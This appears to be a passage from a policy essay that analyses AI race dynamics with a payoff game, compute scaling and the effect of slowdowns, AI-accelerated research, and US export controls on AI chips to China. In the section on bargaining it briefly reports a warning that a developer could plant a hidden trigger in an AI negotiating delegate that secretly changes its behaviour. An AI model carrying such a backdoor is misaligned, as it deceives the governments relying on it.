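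But the result depends on the payoff of 4 for racing alone. Suppose racing alone is dangerous to the racer, perhaps because it might lose control of its own AI, and this lowers the payoff to 2.5. Each side now does better by matching the other, so both restraining and both racing are stable outcomes. A's choice depends on p, the probability it gives to B restraining. A's expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p from restraining and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p from racing, so A should restrain if p is above two-thirds.

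Verification can raise p, A's estimate of the chance that B is restraining. Suppose p starts at 50 per cent, so A races. Inspectors then look for a forbidden training run in B's data centres. They have a 90 per cent chance of reporting that they found nothing if B is restraining, and a 20 per cent chance if B is cheating. After a clean report, p rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82 per cent, and A does better to restrain, even though the danger and the payoffs have not changed.

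In the original game, a clean inspection report wouldn't be enough to make A restrain, because racing is worth 4 to A even when A is certain that B is restraining. Verification helps in that game only if the other country can respond to cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a lone racer with probability q, early enough for its rival to start racing too, so that both end up with 2. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − q) + 2q, or 4 − 2q, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint if q is above one half. If q is three-quarters, cheating is worth 2.5, the same as when racing alone was dangerous. Restraint also becomes less risky, because a country whose rival cheats now expects 1.75 instead of 1. With both changes, A should restrain if p is above one-third.

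Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a different sort of race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, the teams cannot agree to stop. Each team chooses how much care to take, knowing that more care will slow it down, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. The danger can grow with the number of teams and with how much they dislike another team winning. It also grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that discovers a rival close behind has a reason to take less care.

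This does not necessarily count against verification, because the two models involve different information. Restraint becomes safer when inspectors report that a rival has kept to an agreement, but it may become less safe if they reveal that the rival is only a month behind. If both models are roughly right, an agreement should let inspectors check compliance without disclosing how capable each side's systems are, which may be difficult.

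The payoffs in the table are invented, and nobody knows which version is closer to reality. Fisher and Severini fear that belief in a race could create one, which could happen only in the dangerous version.

### Where competitive pressure is weaker

Competition can take a long time to eliminate countries that adopt a rule, especially if the rule barely slows growth. Suppose a country would otherwise grow by 3 per cent a year, and a rule lowers that by 0.1 percentage points. After 20 years its economy would be about 2 per cent smaller than it would have been, and hardly any rival could conquer or replace it as a result. A rule that stopped growth entirely would leave the economy about 45 per cent smaller, which is much more dangerous. Competition is therefore a better argument against a total ban on AI than against a requirement to test it. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined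 a lot in the modern era, though he thinks claims about losing ground to an adversary still motivate governments.

In some areas selection could be very fast. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report that Dafoe co-wrote, points out that as AI becomes cheaper and more available, both attackers and defenders of computer systems have a reason to use much more of it. A bank that refused to use AI in its defences might suffer for it within days.

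Rivals can also misjudge the payoffs. If governments act on what they imagine will happen, as in the wind tunnel example, a bad forecast can start a race that the technology didn't require. Selection may eventually put a country that overestimated the benefits of racing at a disadvantage, but the country could have caused an accident by then.

Competitors often operate under rules that institutions wrote. In 2010 trading algorithms set off a sudden sell-off in the US stock market, which wiped out trillions of dollars on paper before emergency measures halted trading. Stock exchanges still use such halts, and no trader loses ground to a rival during one because everyone has to stop at the same time. A national government can also impose a safety rule on all the AI companies in its territory without putting any of them behind the others. But no authority above the United States and China can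 impose a rule on both, so the argument that competition forces rivals to keep going is stronger for states than for companies in the same country.

### Whether a country in a race should deregulate

Many politicians have concluded from the rivalry that they should regulate AI less. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, though it never became law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and tries to refute it without assuming that countries will cooperate.

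He argues that deregulation makes sense only if it gives a country a lasting lead, rules seriously slow innovation, and getting ahead without safeguards improves national security. He rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by removing rules might soon disappear. He thinks good rules can speed innovation by reducing uncertainty, and cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato that found environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness. He also argues that without safeguards, AI will make disinformation and biological weapons easier for a country's enemies as well as its friends to produce.

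If Abiri is right, the payoff of 4 for racing alone is too high even for a country that cares only about its own security. Some regulation would then be worth having whatever rivals did, even without a treaty.

The shrinking gap is weaker evidence than Abiri suggests. A government could reply that losing two months matters more when a rival is only two months behind, and even a short lead might be decisive if AI systems began to speed up AI research. The evidence from environmental rules doesn't transfer easily either, because a factory that fits filters can keep making the same product, while a strict limit on training could prevent a company from making its product at all. Abiri's argument therefore works better for safety tests, disclosure and liability than for slowing development.

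### Barriers to an agreement

Slowing the pace itself would probably take an agreement or threat that changes what rivals expect. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want many of the dangerous capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect deterrence instead, with states threatening to sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance. In the game, sabotage would lower the payoff from racing alone, much as inspection does, but without a treaty. However, a state would have to find its rival's projects and attack them without starting a war, so sabotage isn't obviously easier than inspection.

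In *Global AI Governance* (*International Affairs*, 2024), Huw Roberts and colleagues are less pessimistic about cooperation, but they also see structural barriers: AI is central to competition between states, international institutions work badly, and governments disagree about which problems matter most. They recommend strengthening existing institutions rather than waiting for an ambitious new one. Abiri quotes their observation that cooperation depends on "states' threat perceptions, levels of trust and alignment of interests". Trust is roughly what p measures in the game. All three factors can change, but governments can't simply decide to trust each other.

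Dafoe thinks AI might eventually help with the bargaining. Negotiators often conceal what they would accept, because revealing it gives the other side an advantage. Two governments could each send an AI delegate into a sealed system that outputs only a proposed deal or reports that there is none, so neither would learn the other's secrets. But each government would have to trust the delegates, and Dafoe warns that a developer could hide a trigger in a model that completely changes its behaviour and is very hard for the other side to detect.

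## How much of AI progress comes from compute scaling, and what would slowing it do?

Rivals who agreed to slow AI down would have to limit something inspectors could count, and compute is the obvious candidate. The effect of a compute limit would depend on how much AI progress comes from adding compute and how much would continue if compute stopped growing.

### The case for compute

*The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, makes the best-known version of this case. Sutton saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helped for a while, but then a more general method that could use more computing power overtook it. For example, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied mainly on searching enormous numbers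 of moves. Methods of this kind kept winning because computing power kept getting cheaper, a trend known as Moore's law.

Algorithms matter in Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", though people sometimes take it to mean that they hardly do. Search and learning, the two methods he recommended, are families of algorithms. He thought the best algorithms were those that keep improving as they get more compute.

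In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, put numbers on the pattern. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next word in text it has not seen. Loss fell smoothly as compute grew. A common form of this "scaling law" is

L = E + kC⁻ᵇ,

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and k and b are positive numbers that researchers estimate from experiments. If b is 0.15, close to what DeepMind researchers' estimates of 2022 imply, then ten times as much compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 30 per cent. The next tenfold increase cuts what is left by another 30 per cent. Steady progress therefore requires compute to keep multiplying. It also requires more data, because a company with plenty of chips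 but too little text will do worse than the formula predicts.

*Trends in AI*, which the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or about 10,000x in total. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the annual growth rate is 4x to 6x.

### How scaling spread beyond pretraining

The early scaling laws describe pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In January 2025 many researchers thought this stage was nearing its limits. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all been disappointed by their latest big pretraining runs. Some leading researchers blamed a shortage of text. One estimate put the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens (small pieces of words),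 and leading models already seemed to use around 15 trillion.

Developers found uses for compute beyond pretraining. One was reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Another was inference, the running of a finished model, which can now spend a long time working through a problem before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first of these "reasoning models" in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A policy that limited only pretraining would have missed much of this progress.

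Pretraining then recovered, at least at OpenAI, which in November 2026 published a measure of pretraining loss for 13 of its models. Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure had barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in those years must have come almost entirely from the later stages of training and from reasoning.

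The data have weaknesses. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Kaplan (2026) warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also omits reinforcement learning. He is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. And one can't tell from a fall in loss whether a company used more compute or used the same compute better.

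### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Better algorithms let a company train an equally good model with fewer operations. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did, the same chips can do the work of three times as many. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by this gain. With physical compute growing 5x a year and algorithms improving 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year.

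Estimates of the algorithmic gain range from about 2.5x to 6x a year. Genewein and colleagues cite studies that put it at about 3x for image recognition and language, and a more recent one that puts it at about 6x for modern models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5x. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 over seven years, or about 2.5x a year. That figure counts only pretraining loss, at a level of performance that is now very low, so it leaves out whatever researchers have learned about reasoning.

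Because these gains multiply, their logarithms add up, which gives a natural way to divide the credit. If compute grows by a factor c each year and algorithms improve by a factor a, compute's share of the growth in effective compute is

ln c / (ln c + ln a).

With c at 5, the estimates give these shares:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 12.5x | 64% |
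| 3x | 15x | 59% |
| 3.5x | 17.5x | 56% |
| 6x | 30x | 47% |

Compute therefore accounts for about half of the growth, or somewhat more. It is probably the largest single driver, but these figures don't support treating the others as minor.

The table's division between compute and algorithms is also less clear-cut than it looks, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They test an idea by training models with and without it. Some ideas help large models much more than small ones, so a laboratory with few chips might never learn that they work. If compute had stopped growing in 2020, algorithms would probably have improved more slowly too, and the table would count some of the lost progress under algorithms.

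Whitfill and colleagues model the extreme case, in which experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Algorithms can then keep improving at a steady rate only if compute keeps growing, and halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of algorithms. In the model, the same is true of METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months while compute also grew at a steady rate.

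Two trends rising together doesn't show that one causes the other, so Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. In both families, time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top of that range. They don't consider the result decisive. It supports the part of their model that links compute to capability, but doesn't test the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute alone.

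### What a slowdown would buy

Suppose an agreement cuts the growth of training compute from 5x to 2.5x a year for two years, while algorithms go on improving at 3x. Training compute ends up 6.25 times as large as at the start, when it would have been 25 times as large, so developers are short by a factor of 4. Growth then returns to normal. Effective compute grows 15x a year, so developers need

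ln 4 / ln 15 = 0.51 years,

or about six months, to make up a factor of 4. Every target they would have reached after the two years now arrives about six months late, whether it was three years away or ten. More generally, cutting compute growth from c to d for T years causes a delay of T × ln(c/d) / ln(ca).

If the cut is permanent, effective compute grows 7.5x a year, and the time to any target is multiplied by ln 15 / ln 7.5, or about 1.34. A target three years away would take about four years to reach, and one six years away would take about eight. The delay is therefore longer for more distant targets, whereas a temporary limit causes a fixed delay.

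These results change if algorithms improve faster or depend on compute:

| Assumption about algorithms | Delay from a two-year cut | Extra time if the cut is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| They improve 3x a year whatever happens to compute | 6 months | 34% |
| They improve 6x a year whatever happens to compute | 5 months | 26% |
| Their growth rate falls in proportion to that of compute | 10 months | 76% |

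The last row follows Whitfill and colleagues' model. On a log scale, growth of 2.5x a year is 57 per cent as fast as growth of 5x, so all progress runs at 57 per cent of its usual speed, and two years produce a little over one year's usual progress. Algorithms probably depend on compute to some extent, so a two-year cut would likely delay progress by between six and ten months if developers can't catch up afterwards.

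But companies might catch up after a temporary limit on training runs. If factories keep making chips in the meantime, companies will have a stock of spare chips and untested ideas when the limit ends. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this kind of catch-up explains OpenAI's recent acceleration. In this explanation, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research to a large supply of compute. The post doesn't present this as certain. If it is right, OpenAI recovered very quickly from two years of stalled pretraining, and a temporary cap on training runs could delay progress by much less than six months. A limit on chip production would leave no such stock to draw on.

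The calculation also assumes that a given capability always needs the same effective compute. A new method that needed far less would make any limit on compute less useful. If the agreement covered only some countries, developers elsewhere could reach the target on the old schedule.

### What could slow compute growth anyway

A training run's compute depends on how many chips it uses, how fast each chip is and how long the run lasts. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training is rising 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x, which together make training compute grow about 5x a year. Spending contributes far more to this growth than better chips do, and it already includes the cost of running chips for longer.

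The length of training runs has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, but this can't continue for much longer. Once a run takes more than about nine months, a company would usually do better to start later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI expects frontier developers to reach this limit around 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from 2025 to 2029. Unless they compensate, for example by using more chips at once, compute growth will drop from 5x to about 3.6x a year. Reaching any target would then take about 14 per cent longer, even without government action.

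Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If it grew 3.5x a year, it would pass $12 trillion in two years, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry because most of the world's AI compute belongs to others. Their share can still rise, but not forever. Once it stops rising, their compute can grow only about as fast as total chip production, and the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year.

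This is the same rate as in the imagined agreement. If the market alone slows growth to 2.5x, a treaty that sets the limit at 2.5x will make no difference, even if it is strictly enforced. To have an effect, it would have to set a lower limit or begin while the leading companies were still gaining share.

OpenAI's spending forecasts imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. When Whitfill and colleagues put these forecasts into their model, the projected arrival of systems that complete month-long tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay was seven years. These figures date from 2025 and rest on the assumption that algorithmic progress needs ever more experimental compute.

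It is harder to predict when physical limits will take effect. The largest data centres now use nearly a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That would mean the biggest single site grows only a little over 2x a year, so developers who want 5x a year will have to train across several sites or give more of each site to training. Chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, saw no major obstacle in compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, though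 METR had little confidence in this conclusion.

Governments can tax chips, restrict their export, and either refuse permits for data centres and power stations or subsidise their construction. They have much less control over how fast chip designs improve. Limits on construction would also take time to have an effect, because existing sites could support much larger training runs. A company that used all of Colossus 2 for one nine-month run, at 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations. That is nearly 30 times as many as went into Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. If training compute grew 5x a year, it would take about two years to increase that much.

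### AI that speeds up AI research

All these calculations treat algorithms as the work of human researchers, but AI systems now do part of that work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an 11-week study of the effect. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guessed that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

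Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Globaia reports. METR thinks this lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, but too low if the rivals' earlier models had been better tuned to the tests. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. A person who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

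Anthropic's progress may have sped up in late 2025 because it took up large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, rather than because of help from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to have helped much. Anthropic had no such jump until late 2025. METR's finding about compute doesn't exclude this explanation, since a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without its total growing any faster. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since, so both explanations may be partly right.

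The larger question is whether the process could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask what happens to the rate of algorithmic improvement when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. Call the direct effect s, which is usually small because good ideas get harder to find. Better algorithms also raise AI capabilities by r per cent, and each 1 per cent gain in capabilities speeds up research by q per cent. Progress accelerates without any growth in compute or human labour if

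s + qr > 1.

For instance, if s is 0.4, q is 0.5 and r is 0.8, the sum is 0.8, and progress gradually slows unless somebody adds more people or chips. If q is 0.9 instead, the sum is 1.12, and each improvement brings the next one sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration of AI progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate of the actual increase per point since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent. They stress that both numbers are very uncertain and that the effect seems to be growing stronger.

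Limits on compute will slow progress less if AI makes algorithms improve faster while needing little extra compute. For example, if algorithmic gains rise from 3x to 9x a year, a two-year cut in compute growth from 5x to 2.5x a year delays later targets by a little over four months instead of six. If progress could sustain itself without new chips, limiting compute growth might slow it but could not stop it.

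However, AI systems that do research run on chips, and so do the experiments they propose. A thousand AI systems that each have an idea to test will need far more compute than a thousand people who each have one good idea a month. If chips turn out to be the bottleneck, limiting them will slow both the training of new models and the research that improves them. Which effect is larger depends partly on how laboratories divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues list this breakdown among the most important figures that companies have not published.

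Until companies publish those figures, limiting a developer's total compute is safer than capping only the size of its training runs. Under a cap on training runs alone, a company can use the freed chips for experiments and for AI systems that do research, and make up some of the lost ground with better algorithms.

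## Have controls on chips and computing power changed anything?

A limit on total compute can work only if some authority can find the chips, count them and keep them away from anyone who breaks the rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to control in this way than the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable, because a large training run needs a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. It is excludable, because two companies can't both have the same chip. It is quantifiable, because anyone who knows the number and type of a company's chips can estimate how many operations they can perform. There are also few companies that can make the chips. Algorithms are much harder to control, because once a researcher publishes a better method, everyone can use it and no inspector can count the people who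 do.

The lever view depends on these properties. Its largest test so far is the American effort, begun in October 2022, to keep advanced AI chips from China.

### Where the supply chain is narrow

The AI chip supply chain is narrowest near its start, where the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to manufacture most of the world's leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which has only three major suppliers. Data-centre operators then install the finished chips by the thousand.

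Controls on the early stages of chip production make it harder for a country to replace the chips it can't buy. According to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have all tightened their rules on exporting chipmaking technology to China, and ASML has restricted sales of its high-end machines there. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028.

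Controls are harder to enforce further along the supply chain. A lithography machine is the size of a bus, and ASML sells only dozens of the most advanced ones a year. Nvidia sells millions of chips, each of which would fit in a suitcase. Customers can also use a chip without having it, by renting time on it over the internet. Individual chips and their users are therefore not as easy to detect as factories and large data centres.

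### The controls from 2022 to December 2026

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricted China's ability to buy advanced AI chips or make its own. BIS said it was concerned about chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia responded by designing versions with slower connections between chips, which it could still sell to China. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by judging chips on performance density, roughly their computing power for their size, instead of connection speed. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that BIS also required licences for more countries because Chinese buyers were using middlemen abroad. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory.

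Policy then became less consistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports. In April the administration had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, but by August it was allowing them in return for a share of the revenue.

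In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, which was about 18 months behind its best chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that China could receive no more than half as many chips as American customers, that each chip had to pass through the United States for testing, and that the US government took a 25 per cent tariff.

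This time the restrictions came from Beijing, which in January 2026 limited H200 purchases to special circumstances, such as university research. One source quoted in BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) called this "basically a ban for now". Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related licensed products to China for the quarter ending in October, but around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips, without explaining why.

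Meanwhile, many Chinese companies were renting the chips they couldn't buy. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention renting. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there served customers in China. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule always prohibited this.

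A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, expressly covers renting. An operator anywhere outside the United States needs a licence to give a Chinese company access to more than the equivalent of about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get one, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, unless the buyer is based in the United States. In early December, H200 shipments had stopped and the rental rule was in force, but many existing contracts could continue without a licence for about ten more weeks.

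Technology explains little of this back and forth. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials also had a strategic argument that limited sales might weaken China's drive to build its own chips. Governments could restrict sales throughout, and they chose how strictly to do so. This fits the political-choice view better than the fixed-course view.

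### How many chips China obtained anyway

Smugglers have supplied China with a lot of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. The low end is close to what indictments and press investigations document, while the higher estimates allow for undetected smuggling.

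Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, identifies other routes, including purchases by Chinese universities.

Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that the United States had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025. When one visited a company's warehouse in Southeast Asia that December, the company allegedly showed him dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones, which it had sent to China. Prosecutors say it had bought at least $510 million worth of servers. The government plans to have 20 officers by the end of 2026 and perhaps 65 a year later, so some of the leakage may be due to low spending on enforcement.

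Despite the smuggling, the controls may have had an effect, because Chinese companies might have bought far more chips in an open market. By early 2026, they had reportedly ordered about 2 million H200s for that year alone, roughly three times Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025. Buyers sometimes order more than they need when they expect a shortage, so true demand may have been lower, but even half of those orders would have exceeded that estimate.

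China's own factories have not filled the gap. Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, according to estimates from the Institute for Progress cited by the Hudson Institute, both American think tanks. Hudson also says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

### How much compute China has

IFP estimates that China gets about 24 per cent of its AI compute by renting chips abroad and another 22 per cent from smuggled chips. If so, nearly half comes through channels that the United States has tried to close or is now closing. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts the rented compute at the equivalent of about a million H100s, which implies a total of a little over 4 million. Yet the investor page *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) gives 1.7 million for the end of 2026.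 *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, describes its own estimate as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, because nobody outside China knows how much the country rents or smuggles.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) models how the controls could change the balance of computing power between the United States and China. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. The figures below show the projected American advantage in 2030. Under loose controls, China can rent American chips through approved American cloud companies. Under strict controls, Washington stops smuggling, unlicensed renting and H200 sales.

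| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Loose controls | 5x | 3x |
| Strict controls | 17x | 5x |

Strict controls multiply the American advantage by 3.4 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only by about 1.7 if it grows fast. The effect of the chip controls therefore depends heavily on the controls on lithography machines and memory. The comparison in the table holds only if strict controls don't themselves make Chinese production grow faster. If they moved China from slow to fast growth, the advantage would be 5x under either policy, and the strict controls would have gained nothing by 2030. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies.

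Part of China's shortage is also Beijing's doing, because a Chinese governance institution is keeping 600,000 H200 chips held in Hong Kong out of Chinese data centres. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so these chips would add about a seventh to a total of 4.2 million H100 equivalents.

### Why a small gap doesn't show that the controls failed

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. ChinaTalk estimates that the true lag is about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models private for a while and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to nine months.

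The controls could have slowed China substantially even though it is only seven months behind the United States after four years of them, because their effect is the difference between China now and China without them. IFP has estimated some of the factors behind the lag. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese developers recover about half of that through distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. That leaves 6.5 months, close to the observed lag.

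A rough calculation shows how much of the lag the controls might explain. If R is the American advantage in compute and f is the share of the resulting lead that Chinese developers recover by copying, the lag in months is

13 × (ln R / ln 16) × (1 − f).

With R at 16 and f at one half, this gives a lag of 6.5 months. If R would have been 4 without the controls, the lag would have been 3.25 months, so the controls would account for half of the 6.5 months. Nobody knows what R would have been, but American companies would have had more chips anyway because they are much richer. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. If R would have been 12 without the controls, the controls would explain less than a month of the lag.

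The formula also shows why copying makes chip controls look weaker. If Chinese developers couldn't copy anything, moving from 4x to 16x would set them back 6.5 months instead of 3.25. ChinaTalk suspects that they gain even more than IFP assumes, because they can also buy last year's training data cheaply and read about methods that already work.

If progress sped up, China's models could also fall further behind on tests of capability while staying the same number of months behind. A seven-month lag equals about 8 points on Epoch AI's index if the best score rises by 14 points a year, but only about 4 if it rises half as fast.

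The rental rule should offer a better test because it quickly closes a large channel. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented chips at about a fifth of China's compute but a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models, since foreign data centres group them in larger clusters. The six months in the title refer to a lead in compute, and a lead in capability would probably be shorter. Losing a third of usable compute would set China back about two months by IFP's conversion, before accounting for any copying. The delay would be longer by the end of 2027, when China had been on course to rent the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s.

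There are early signs of an effect. The data-centre operator Damac cancelled a $49 million land deal in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. Moonshot, a Beijing company, rents most of its training compute abroad. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Zhipu is already late with a flagship model.

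These reports are weak evidence about the rule's effect, though, because American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. One source attributed part of Zhipu's existing delay to such safeguards. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the rule, these defences or Beijing's own limits on H200s mattered most.

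Enforcement is also uncertain. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of supplying Chinese customers, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only after a November 2026 scandal made the case public.

### DeepSeek and the case that controls backfired

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. The company claimed that training cost about $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and many people concluded that chip controls had failed.

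The figure covered only the final training run of the model DeepSeek used to build R1, and DeepSeek's technical report explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments. The company also trained that model on H800s, the slowed-down chips that Nvidia could sell to China until BIS tightened the rule in October 2023. DeepSeek's success therefore reflects a gap in the first rule as well as very good engineering. Some of the saving was also to be expected, because training gets cheaper everywhere as algorithms improve.

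DeepSeek showed that a company with far fewer chips can come close to the frontier, but nobody knows how good its model would have been with ten times as many chips.

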